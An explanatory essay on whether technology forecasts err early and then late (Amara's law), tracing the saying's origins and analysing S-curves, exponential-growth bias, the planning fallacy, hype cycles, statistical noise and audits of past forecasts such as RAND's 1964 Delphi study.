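# Do technology forecasts err early and then late? A test of Amara's law

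## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an American engineer who spent 18 years at the Stanford Research Institute. In 1970 he became president of the Institute for the Future, a California non-profit that helps companies and governments think about the long term. Technologists repeat the saying frequently, often as settled wisdom.

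If Amara's law is true, forecasters should make their near dates later and their distant dates earlier. For example, someone who expects a certain kind of AI in three years would add time, and someone who expects it in thirty would subtract time. This advice depends on where the short run ends and what sort of forecast the law covers, and the usual wording specifies neither.

### The wording and its history

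The standard wording of Amara's law contrasts the short run, in which we "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology", with the long run, in which we underestimate it. This wording opens Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague at the institute.

The claim is usually dated to 1978, but it is hard to find a document that supports the date. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law*, a blog entry, gives only the year and Amara's job title. Likens and Goldhammer (2026), in *When Amara’s Law meets horizon X*, an article for the consultancy PwC, also date it to 1978. Amara wrote several institute reports that year, including one on the social impact of computers, and the sentence may be in one of them. It may also be older. Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, a column for *The Times*, quotes the forecaster Paul Saffo,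 who worked for Amara from 1984. Saffo expects the first instance to be in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s, and remembers writing the idea down in private research journals in the mid-1980s.

People at the institute were using the name by June 2001. In a mailing-list post titled *Amara's law*, Atkins (2001) passes on an email in which Richard Dalton of the institute corrects a newsletter for crediting the idea to Saffo. Dalton adds that colleagues disagree about the exact wording, so the version now usually quoted may well be one colleague's memory of it.

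The earliest printed version with a firm source is by the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) that people overrate what one year can achieve and underrate what five or ten can. Licklider called this "a modern maxim", which suggests that it was already in circulation. Saffo finds vaguer forms as far back as the early 1900s, and considers the idea a fixture of research on how innovations spread since Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* in the early 1960s. Saffo credits Amara with stating the idea crisply and applying it to business forecasting. Amara considered it more an observation than a law, and was a little uncomfortable with the name "Amara's law".

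Bill Gates supplied the other famous version, which contrasts the next two years with the next ten. WIST (2023), a quotations site, traces it to the afterword of the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*. According to GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* (2025), the 1995 hardback barely mentioned the internet, which then grew so fast that Gates and a co-author, Peter Rinearson, went back over every sentence and added 20,000 words for the paperback. They had underestimated how much would change within a year, which is the opposite of the short-term error the maxim describes.

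Farnam Street's *Gates’ Law* quotes a self-help version of the claim, which is about what people can achieve in a year and in ten years and doesn't mention technology.

### Why almost any history fits

Ridley's column gives the most precise version of the claim, which is that expectations for an innovation are too high over its first ten years, roughly correct at fifteen, and too low over twenty. The Shorenstein Center's *Paul Saffo, at The Institute For The Future* describes Saffo's thirty-year rule, in which a technology often fails in its first decade out of the laboratory, starts to take hold amid more failures in its second, and then has a third wave.

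| Version | Short run | Long run | What people misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1965 | 1 year | 5 or 10 years | what can be done |
| Amara, standard wording | no length given | no length given | the effect of a technology |
| Gates, 1996 | 2 years | 10 years | what will happen |
| Ridley | 10 years | 20 years | the impact of an innovation |

Licklider and Gates treat ten years as the long run, while Ridley treats it as the short run. If people in 2010 overestimated how much technology would change by 2020, that supports Ridley's version and contradicts Gates's, yet both are called Amara's law.

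The word "effect" is just as loose. It could mean that the thing exists, that people buy it, that it makes money or that it changes how they live, and these can happen decades apart. Ridley's historical examples show how much room this leaves:

- Scientists released a draft of the human genome in 2000, and ten years later critics were calling the project hype.
- Richard Trevithick built the first steam locomotive in 1802, and by 1814 most people had lost interest.
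- Inventors had perfected electric lamps, dynamos and motors by 1885, but electricity did not transform factories until the early decades of the twentieth century.
- William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* imagined a world of linked computers in 1984, and by Ridley's account the vision looked a bit overrated fifteen years later.

Ridley counts all of these as confirmations, including the last, although fifteen years is when people are supposed to get it about right.

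It is hard to think of a successful technology that would fail this test, since almost all of them disappointed somebody at some stage. A technology that never recovers doesn't refute the law either, because a believer can always reply that the short run isn't over. A technology that really does surprise people can be called an exception. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota quote Licklider's maxim against the idea that everything moves faster in "Internet time", and then list the web browser as an exception to the maxim. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observes in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* that an optimist and a pessimist can read Amara's sentence differently. The wording is also loose enough for Likens and Goldhammer to write that the law "held" for almost half a century, with the internet as their first example.

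Picking examples from the successes makes this worse. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, a short essay, mentions underwater cities and commuting by helicopter, which people overestimated in the short run and, so far, in the long run too. It also mentions railways, cars, computers and mobile phones, whose spread surprised the public and sometimes even the inventors. A fair test has to start from a list of forecasts, including the badly wrong ones, and needs a way to score them.

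### Scoring a forecast

Suppose that in 2010 an engineer forecasts that a delivery robot will go on sale in 2015, and that it goes on sale in 2020. The *horizon* of the forecast is the number of years between its making and the date it names, here five. Two measures describe the miss:

signed timing error = actual year − forecast year = 2020 − 2015 = +5 years

stretch factor = actual wait ÷ forecast wait = (2020 − 2010) ÷ (2015 − 2010) = 2

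A positive error means that the forecast was optimistic, or *too early*, because it named a date before the event. A negative error means that it was *too late*. The stretch factor measures the error relative to the length of the wait. If the engineer had named 2015 back in 1965, the error would still be +5, but the stretch factor would be only 1.1.

The engineer made a *date forecast*, which says when something will happen. A *quantity forecast* says how large something will be in a given year, for instance that 10,000 of the robots will be at work in 2015. If the real figure is 2,000 in 2015 and reaches 10,000 in 2020, the quantity forecast was five times too high and the matching date forecast was five years too early. Both describe the same error in different units. With prices, a forecaster who expects too much progress will predict a figure that is too *low*. *How predictable is technological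 progress?* (2015) has a procedure for quantity forecasts that suits Amara's law well. It sorts the errors by horizon, with a positive sign where progress was slower than predicted, and tests whether they tend to be positive or negative.

A forecaster also has to say which event counts. A *capability milestone* is the point at which a system can do a task, such as carrying a parcel to a front door. A *deployment milestone* is the point at which the system is in regular use at a stated scale. Brooks remarks in *My Dated Predictions* that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept. If that is right, a forecast can be accurate about the capability and far too early about the deployment, and an auditor who confuses the two could judge the same forecast either way.

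Finally, some forecasts are *unresolved*, meaning that the event has not happened by the time somebody checks. If the robot were still not on sale in 2026, the error on the 2015 forecast would be at least +11 years.

### Three readings and what would refute them

On the *horizon reading*, the error depends on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. Short-horizon forecasts are too optimistic and long-horizon forecasts too pessimistic, so the average signed timing error should start positive and turn negative at some point as the horizon grows. Ridley's book *How Innovation Works* gives this version in a passage that a reader, Zender, copied into online notes. Ridley writes there that people get it about right when "looking fifteen years ahead".

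Long-horizon forecasts that also come out too early would refute the horizon reading, and so would short-horizon forecasts that show no optimism. For the law to hold, the stretch factor must fall below 1 at long horizons. A drop from 3 at short horizons to 1.5 at long ones would not be enough, because a factor of 1.5 means the forecasts are still too early.

Two problems with scoring forecasts can produce Amara's pattern even if forecasters are unbiased. First, a forecast with a two-year horizon can be too late by at most two years, since the event cannot precede the forecast, but it can be too early by any amount. Short-horizon averages therefore lean towards "too early", so it helps to count how many forecasts fell on each side as well as averaging the errors. Second, if forecasts made in 2010 named 2060, an auditor in 2026 can give a final score only to those whose events have already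 happened, and all of those are too late. An audit that drops the unresolved forecasts will therefore find pessimism at long horizons. It is safer to include only forecasts whose named dates have passed, and to score any that are still unresolved at their minimum error, which is the time elapsed since the named date.

The *sequence reading* measures time from the birth of the technology. Forecasts made in its early years give dates that are too early, and forecasts made after the first disappointments give dates that are too late, regardless of how far ahead those dates are. Ridley tells this story in the column, where fifteen years ahead becomes fifteen years "down the line". Excitement comes first, then about ten years in which little seems to happen, then cynics who dismiss the technology as hype just as it is about to spread. Consultants' "hype cycle" charts show much the same curve,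 and Ridley expected driverless cars to follow it.

The sequence reading is wrong if forecasts were still too early after the disappointment set in, or if the initial ones were not too early. Testing it requires fixing the date of the disappointment before looking at the errors. Otherwise a forecast may end up in the wrong phase, as Ridley's best-known example does. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet would turn out to have mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. Ridley offers this as typical of what people say once the initial hype subsides, but Krugman was writing in the middle of the dotcom boom, and the bubble did not burst until 2000. The prediction also gives little support to the horizon reading. Seven years falls within Ridley's short run, when forecasts should be too optimistic, and Gates's maxim covers only two years and ten,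 not the years between.

The two readings differ on two kinds of forecast, so those are the ones worth collecting. When a disappointed forecaster looks only a few years ahead, the horizon reading predicts a date that is too early and the sequence reading predicts one that is too late. When an early enthusiast looks decades ahead, the horizon reading predicts a date that is too late and the sequence reading one that is too early. Most of the quotable cases don't help, because both readings predict the same error. For example, Gates wrote in *The Road Ahead* that programs recreating some elements of human intelligence were unlikely to arrive in his lifetime, and noted that every prediction of major advances in AI had so far been too optimistic. His forecast looked far ahead and was made after the disappointments, so it was too late, as both readings predict.

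A third claim concerns how a technology affects society after it arrives, rather than when it arrives. The economist Shane Greenstein interprets the law this way in Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law*, a 2026 column for the magazine *IEEE Micro*. One example is music compression. The MP3 format worked, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted it, but there were no licences or payment systems to build a business on. A reasonable observer at the time might have concluded that people had exaggerated the technology's impact. Two decades later, streaming had changed how the industry produced, distributed and sold music. People could have misjudged this impact without getting any dates wrong. *Futurism’s Track Record*, an informal look at old predictions, also separates timing from social effects. It found that futurists did fairly well at predicting what would be feasible, were often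 too optimistic about when, and showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences.

A claim about the size of social effects concerns a quantity, so results could refute it. Testing it would require forecasts of a specific measure, such as jobs or revenue, for both an early and a late year. The claim fails if the early effects matched or exceeded the forecasts, or if the late effects fell short. *Future Hype* makes a different complaint, that people overrate new inventions and underrate the ones they grew up with, like concrete and the telephone. No forecast could settle that complaint, because it is about how people value what they already have.

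Some forecasts of social effects get the direction of change wrong, so the size of the error can't be measured. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of the railways, which both supporters and opponents expected to replace horses. But the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, because people and goods still needed them to get to the station.

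## What could make forecasts err early and then late?

Optimism alone could explain the first half of Amara's law and pessimism alone the second, but a full explanation has to show why the error reverses as the horizon grows or as the technology ages. Most of the psychological and economic explanations cover only one half. Random error in the forecasts can produce both halves without any psychological bias.

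### A straight line against an S-curve

The share of people who use a new product usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so its graph looks like a stretched S. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, trace the standard account of this pattern to the 1960s. Everett Rogers sorted adopters into five groups, from innovators to laggards. In a model by Bass, the chance that a non-user adopts depends on how many others already have. Growth is slow at first because few users can recommend the product, and slow at the end because hardly anyone is left to persuade.

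The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which the share of eventual users who have adopted by year *t* is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here *m* is the midpoint, the year in which half have adopted, and *r* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose *m* is 10, *r* is 0.6, and a forecaster at launch expects adoption to rise by 5 percentage points a year.

| Year | Forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
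| 5 | 25% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 75% | 95% |

This one simple mistake produces both of the errors that Amara's law describes. The forecast is five times the actual share at year 5 and 20 points too low at year 15. The forecast dates are also too early at first and too late afterward. The forecaster expects a 25% share in year 5, but it arrives in year 8.2, which is a signed timing error of +3.2 years and a stretch factor of 1.6. The forecaster expects 75% in year 15, but it arrives in year 11.8, an error of −3.2 years and a stretch factor of 0.8.

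The example works neatly because the line passes through the midpoint of the curve, so the forecaster is right about when half the users will have adopted and wrong only about the path. A forecast of 10 points a year would reach 50% in year 5 and stay at 100% from year 10, and would never be too low. A forecast of 2 points a year would be too low from about year 7. The switch from too high to too low can therefore come at almost any time, or not at all.

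A forecaster who extends an observed trend in a straight line can underestimate adoption in both the short and long run. In year 5 of the example, adoption is growing by 2.7 percentage points a year. A forecast at that rate is already too low after one year, and it gives 18% for year 10, when the actual share is 50%. Extending a straight line is therefore enough to explain the long-run underestimate, but the short-run overestimate also requires a forecaster who was confident at launch that the product would succeed.

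Greenstein attributes that misplaced confidence to obstacles that engineers rarely see from the laboratory. Inside an organisation, a new tool has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, training and the resistance of people with settled routines. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, changed its design after learning that dentists were most enthusiastic about coloured overlays they could show to patients, who often leave without getting a diagnosed cavity filled. Later, thousands of firms copy what works and build whatever else the technology needs, and their combined effect is larger than anyone could have planned. Greenstein traces both errors to looking at the technology and ignoring the economy around it. This fits the S-curve well, but Greenstein's evidence is a handful of successful products, with no set of forecasts to compare them with.

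Knowing that adoption is S-shaped doesn't do much to help forecasters correct their errors either, because nobody knows the curve's midpoint or steepness at launch. Shi and Herniman note that some innovations don't follow the classic curve, and that the curve has little or no predictive power before the first adoption.

### Underestimating exponential growth

The early part of an S-curve is close to exponential, meaning the quantity grows by about the same factor each year. People are bad at extending this kind of growth. In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first psychology experiment on this, in which they asked participants to continue exponential series by intuition.

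In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers describe the results of such experiments with a formula. A series that follows y = e^(bx) grows by a factor of e^b at each step. Participants answered as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α was 1 or slightly more and β, the fraction of the exponent they used, was typically below 0.2.

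This has a large effect over several steps. If a quantity doubles each year, a participant with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 acts as if it grew by only 15% a year. After five years the quantity has grown 32-fold, but the participant expects it to have doubled. After ten years it has grown 1,024-fold, but the participant expects it to have quadrupled. Extra data points didn't help, as the paper's title indicates.

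In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that participants made much smaller errors when the series was inverted so that it decreased, whether they saw it as numbers or as a graph. Even so, only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers gave statistically correct answers. If this carries over to technology, people should misjudge the falling price of solar panels less than the rising number of panels.

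Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots of linear and exponential trends, varying the amount of noise, the scale of the vertical axis and how people answered. Participants extended the linear trends accurately and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth. They did so both when they pointed to a position on the graph and when they gave a number, so difficulty with large numbers doesn't fully explain the error.

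The bias also appears over the long periods that matter for Amara's law. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011) found that most participants expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. Someone who saves $1,000 a year at 7% interest has about $13,800 after ten years and about $200,000 after forty. Deposits make up only $10,000 and $40,000 of those totals, so ignoring compound growth causes a small error at first and a much larger one later.

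All of these errors are underestimates, so they can explain why people expect too little in the long run, but not why they expect too much in the short run. Even the long-run explanation is limited, because real growth eventually slows. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, caution that logistic models may be more appropriate for the long run. In the adoption example, the share at first grows by about 82% a year. A forecaster with no exponential growth bias who extended that rate from year 5 would predict 95% for year 10, nearly twice the real figure.

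### The planning fallacy and the rewards for early dates

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the *planning fallacy*, the common tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it by asking students when they would finish various tasks and then checking when they did. The stretch factors below are the average actual time divided by the average forecast.

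| Task | Forecast | Actual | Stretch factor | Finished by forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 | 29.7% |
| Academic projects | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 1.8 | 37.1% |
| Other personal projects | 5.0 days | 9.2 days | 1.8 | 42.5% |
| School assignments, thinking aloud | 6.0 days | 7.1 days | 1.2 | 43.6% |

The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met their own. The averages exclude four of the 37 students, who had still not handed in a thesis two semesters after the survey, so the true delay was longer than the table shows.

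To check whether the students were merely trying to look good, Buehler and colleagues told some of them that the purpose was to test the accuracy of their forecasts. These students were just as optimistic as the rest. In the think-aloud study, 71% of the students' thoughts were about plans for the task, 3% were about possible problems ahead, and 7% were about past experience. In another experiment, the researchers told students to connect relevant past experiences to their forecast, and the optimism disappeared. *Backward planning*, a later paper on making such forecasts more realistic, cites evidence of the same optimism across many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

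Hofstadter's law, a joke from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is that a task takes longer than you expect, even after you allow for Hofstadter's law. His example was computer chess. Early on, people thought a program would be world champion in ten years, and ten years later that seemed more than ten years away. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Rewards can make the optimism worse. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that people are optimistic partly because they enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and that they accept some bad planning in return. The model fits experimental evidence that paying people for accurate forecasts reduces the fallacy and paying them to finish quickly increases it. Buehler and colleagues add that promoters of large public projects may give over-optimistic dates on purpose, to win political approval. In 1957 the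 planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish in early 1963, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973. A company raising money for a new technology has a similar reason to name an early date. Some critics suspect that AI forecasters predict success within their own lifetimes for more personal reasons.

The planning fallacy and these incentives explain only the short-run overestimate. If nothing else affected forecasts, long-range forecasts would also give dates that were too early. In 1871, for example, British Columbia agreed to join Canada on condition that a railway reached the west coast by 1881. The builders finished it in 1885, a stretch factor of 1.4 on a ten-year forecast. Buehler and colleagues chose this case to illustrate optimism, so it doesn't show how common such delays are, but it is the kind of delay the planning fallacy would produce at every horizon.

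Another of their findings suggests how both errors could arise. When observers forecast how long another person would take, they *over*estimated it. If engineers make most of the short-horizon forecasts about a technology and outside commentators make most of the long-horizon ones, an audit that pools them could find Amara's pattern even though no individual forecaster switches from optimism to pessimism. The observers were only judging student assignments, so the finding is weak evidence that outsiders are too pessimistic about technology, but it does give auditors a reason to record who made each forecast.

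### Disappointment and overcorrection

Disappointment is the natural explanation for the sequence reading, which ties the error to the technology's age. The usual illustration is the hype cycle, a chart that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced in 1995. In the chart, publicity about a breakthrough lifts expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when products fail to deliver, then climb gradually to a plateau as people find practical uses.

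The peak of the hype cycle would explain forecasts that are too early. The trough explains forecasts that are too late only if people overcorrect, and a fall in expectations doesn't prove that they did. Suppose someone expects delivery robots in 5 years, becomes discouraged, and now expects them in 15. If the robots arrive in 20, the discouraged forecast was still too early. The cycle's vertical axis shows expectations or, in some versions, visibility, rather than forecast dates, so even a technology that follows the curve perfectly doesn't confirm the sequence reading.

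Many technologies may also not follow the curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and got results that didn't match Gartner's reports. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the annual charts and found that few technologies had gone through an identifiable cycle, and that the charts had missed most of the important technologies since 2000 in their early stages. Speech recognition was on the 1995 chart, when people thought it was almost ready, but it took decades more to mature.

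In August 2024 *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others spread without going through that cycle. Of the technologies that disappoint after early excitement, about six in ten never recover, so the pessimists were right about most of them.

The main evidence on the other side is weaker than it looks. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most of them pass through all five stages. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020), uses Gartner's own hype cycles from 2008 to 2017 to calculate indices for ranking technologies. Gartner's analysts draw the curve first and then place each technology on it, so their placements can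 show how a technology moved along the curve, but not that public expectations had that shape.

There is some independent evidence of hype. Shi and Herniman describe work by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype in all three technologies involved. But Shi and Herniman also find little academic research on the subject, most of which only checks whether hype occurs, using measures such as patents, media coverage and searches. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* and found flaws in the method and in how Gartner gathers information. They call for a mathematical version of the hype cycle that has been tested against data.

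Even a real rise and fall in expectations might have little to do with the technology. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can generate the whole curve, including the recovery. The cycle's timing also fits Amara's law poorly. Gartner estimates that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, but Ridley's version of the law requires about ten years of disappointment, and Saffo's rule requires around thirty years for the whole process.

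The writer David Gerard points out that the hype cycle appeals to advocates of failed technologies because it implies that success is inevitable. Amara's law has the same appeal.

### Noise without any bias

The last explanation is random error, which can produce Amara's pattern without optimism, disappointment or trouble with exponentials. Forecasts that contain a lot of random error will show the pattern when somebody sorts them by horizon, even if the errors are balanced.

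In a hypothetical example, 400 technologies each have one forecaster. The true wait is 3 years for 100 of the technologies, 9 years for 200 and 27 years for the other 100. The forecasters are imprecise but equally likely to guess too short or too long. In each group, half of them get the wait exactly right, a quarter name a third of it and a quarter name three times as much. The table counts the technologies by true wait and forecast.

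| True wait | Forecast: 1 year | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 years | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 27 years | 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| **Typical true wait** | **3** | **5.2** | **9** | **15.6** | **27** |

Of the 100 technologies forecast to take 3 years, 50 do, and the other 50 take 9 years because their forecasters guessed too low. The typical wait is the geometric average, √(3 × 9), or about 5.2 years. The ordinary average would be 6, but the geometric average suits errors that multiply or divide. Half of the 27-year forecasts are also correct, and the other half are for 9-year technologies whose forecasters guessed too high. Their typical wait is √(27 × 9), or about 15.6 years.

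The stretch factor is therefore 1.7 for the 3-year forecasts and 0.6 for the 27-year forecasts, as the horizon reading requires. Counting how many forecasts were too early and how many were too late guards against some other distortions but not this one, because none of the 3-year forecasts were too late and none of the 27-year forecasts were too early.

An unusually short forecast is short partly because the wait really is short and partly because the forecaster happened to guess low. The low guess doesn't affect the true wait, so the true wait tends to be closer to the average than the forecast was. Likewise, an unusually long forecast tends to be longer than the true wait. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

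The general version uses logarithms, so that tripling a wait and dividing it by three count as equal errors. Let the true waits centre on *M* years, and let *k* be the variance of the true waits divided by the variance of the true waits plus that of the noise, all on the log scale. If both follow bell curves on that scale, then

typical true wait = M^(1−k) × (forecast wait)^k

In the example, the noise has the same variance as the true waits, so *k* is ½ and the formula reduces to the square root of the product of *M* and the forecast. If forecasts were perfect, *k* would be 1 and the pattern would vanish. Events would typically take *M* years whatever the forecast if forecasts were worthless, because *k* would then be 0.

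Forecasts that are half noise would still have a correlation of 0.71 with outcomes on the log scale. The correlation was 0.77 for the thesis students, measured in days rather than on the log scale, and 0.81 for the students who thought aloud. For the everyday projects, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.48. These people were forecasting their own work over days or weeks, and forecasts of other people's inventions over decades probably contain at least as much noise.

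The forecasters in the example arguably do have a bias, because they ignore what they could know about typical waits. A careful forecaster whose first guess was 3 years, and who knew that most such technologies take about 9, would have said 5.2 years. Kahneman and Tversky similarly attribute the planning fallacy to people concentrating on the case at hand and neglecting the record of similar ones. But this neglect makes short forecasts too short and long forecasts too long, so the bias has no consistent direction.

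Noise makes forecasts come out too late only when they are longer than the typical wait. If the true waits centred on 50 years instead of 9, a technology forecast to arrive in 27 years would typically take about 37, so the forecast would be too early. For a very difficult technology, even forecasts of several decades may be too early. With the planning fallacy added, forecasts have to be longer still before they come out too late. If every forecaster in the 9-year example were optimistic by the thesis students' factor of 1.6, the point where forecasts switch from too early to too late would move from 9 years to almost 15. That is close to Ridley's figure, but only by coincidence, because the 9 was an arbitrary choice.

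Noise can't account for the sequence reading, because the noise doesn't depend on how old a technology is when someone makes the forecast. An auditor can also check for noise by sorting the same 400 forecasts by how long the technologies *actually* took, which makes the pattern disappear. Among the 9-year technologies, 50 forecasters said 3 years, 100 said 9 and 50 said 27. Real optimism about quick technologies and real pessimism about slow ones would still appear after this sorting, provided that all the events have happened by the time of the audit.

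## What do audits of past technology forecasts show?

Few researchers have checked large collections of old technology forecasts to see whether the predicted dates were too early or too late. A group of American analysts made the main attempts. They found about as many forecasts too late as too early, and no sign that the balance shifts as the forecast horizon grows, which counts against the horizon reading of Amara's law. But they could only measure errors for events that had happened, and many of the events in their long-range sample had not. The forecasts left out for this reason are easiest to restore in a 1964 RAND Corporation study. Including them changes that study's average error from several years too late to at least a decade too early.

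### Audits that measured direction

Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, examined about 300 technology forecasts in their first audit, which they did for the US Department of Defense. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported that the forecasts were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. They tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only method and time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

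*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, compared with 14% at longer ones. These success rates don't show whether the failed forecasts expected technologies too early or too late.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, led a follow-up in 2012 that is the largest of these audits. The analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them against later evidence, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were again more accurate than longer-term ones. The article doesn't report whether forecasts at each time horizon tended to be too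 early or too late, so it can't show whether the direction of error reverses.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is the most relevant audit because it covers only horizons of ten years or more, where Amara's law predicts that forecasts will be too pessimistic. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for it and chose the documents, which include NASA reports, United Nations projections and *The Limits to Growth*. The analysts found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and determined the outcomes of 435. Only 128 of these were about technology, and the rest covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

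Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event missed the named date by no more than 30% of the forecast wait. A forecast made in 1990 that named 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. This is equivalent to a stretch factor between 0.7 and 1.3. If a forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it.

Mullins analysed 423 forecasts after removing 12 outliers. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer ones. The 30% rule makes accuracy look steadier across these groups than it was, because it allows three years of error on a ten-year forecast and nine on a thirty-year one.

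Mullins also calculated signed timing errors, where a positive error again means the forecast date was too early. In the table below, the share fulfilled is the number of forecasts with a dated fulfilment divided by the number analysed.

| Method | Analysed | Fulfilled | Share fulfilled | Mean error (years) | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 58 | 19 | 33% | −6.3 | −6.0 |
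| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 64 | 50% | −0.8 | 0 |
| Models | 107 | 63 | 59% | −1.4 | 0 |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 | 67% | +0.6 | +1.75 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | 69% | −0.4 | 0 |
| Source analysis | 8 | 6 | 75% | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Multiple methods | 7 | 7 | 100% | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Weighting the means by the number of fulfilled forecasts gives an overall error of −1.0 years, which is small for forecasts whose horizons were mostly longer than twenty years. Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. A plot of the errors against the forecast horizon showed no trend.

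### How much the null result is worth

Mullins could easily have missed a trend. The analysts inspected the plot by eye and then tried regression models, but they rejected any model with an adjusted R² below 0.8. In a model with one variable, that requires a correlation of roughly 0.9 between the horizon and the error. Amara's pattern could be real and large enough to matter with a much weaker correlation. The sample also contains no horizons under ten years, so it can't show whether short-range forecasts are too early.

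The claim that every method beat a random guess has a similar problem. Mullins calculated that guessing would succeed 21% of the time, but expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time. The test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, and Mullins reported this assumption as a finding when 58 forecasts were too few to reject it.

Some of the scoring rules also pulled the average error towards zero. For example, the RAND panel forecast in 1964 that the birth rate would still be falling in 1984. It was, so the forecast was given an error of zero, although the panel hadn't predicted when anything would begin. If a forecast of this kind failed, the analysts didn't look for another date and recorded no error, so these forecasts could only add zeros to the average.

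Mullins measured errors from the midpoint of a forecast's range, which works against forecasters who gave wide ranges. A forecast that something would happen between 1975 and 2000 counted as a forecast for mid-1987, so if it happened in 1995, the forecast would be correct but still have an error of +7.5 years.

Most of the 12 outliers err in the other direction. Nine forecasts were too late, by 27 to 42 years, and three were too early, by 25 to 28.5 years. But for five of the nine, the analysts dated the event before the forecast was made. For example, the RAND panel expected soldiers to have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, and the analysts matched this to the bazooka of 1942. The panel presumably knew about the bazooka and meant something else. Dropping those five and restoring the other seven outliers changes the overall average only slightly, from −1.0 to −1.1 years.

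### The forecasts that had not come true

A much larger group, 187 of the 423 forecasts that Mullins analysed, is missing from the timing errors. Mullins counted these forecasts as failures in the success rates but could measure timing errors only for the 236 with a dated fulfilment, because an event that hasn't happened has no date.

Leaving out unresolved forecasts makes forecasts look more pessimistic than they were, because any event that hasn't happened by its forecast date is already late. The three methods with the smallest shares of fulfilled forecasts also have the three most negative mean errors, as one would expect if the omitted forecasts were mostly too early. The omitted forecasts would need an average error of only about +1.2 years to bring the mean for the whole sample up to zero.

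Not all forecast errors can be meaningfully described as early or late. An intergovernmental study from 1979 forecast that the Soviet Union, eastern Europe and Mongolia would produce 16–20% of world output in 2000. Their actual share was about 2%, and the Soviet Union no longer existed. Calling that forecast too early would be odd. The correction makes more sense for forecasts of inventions and achievements, which can arrive later than expected.

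RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) consists mostly of such forecasts. It used the Delphi method, which polls experts repeatedly to move them towards a consensus. The 82 experts considered subjects from medicine to space travel. According to Time's *The Futurists*, they agreed that there would be a permanent base on the moon long before 2000 and that people would have landed on Mars.

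All but one of the expert forecasts that Mullins analysed come from this study. The 19 that came true did so an average of 6.3 years earlier than forecast, which makes the experts look pessimistic. But another 39 had not come true, and an average delay of only about three years on those would cancel out the pessimism. All the RAND forecasts in the sample were for 2000 or earlier, and the analysts checked them between 2015 and 2018.

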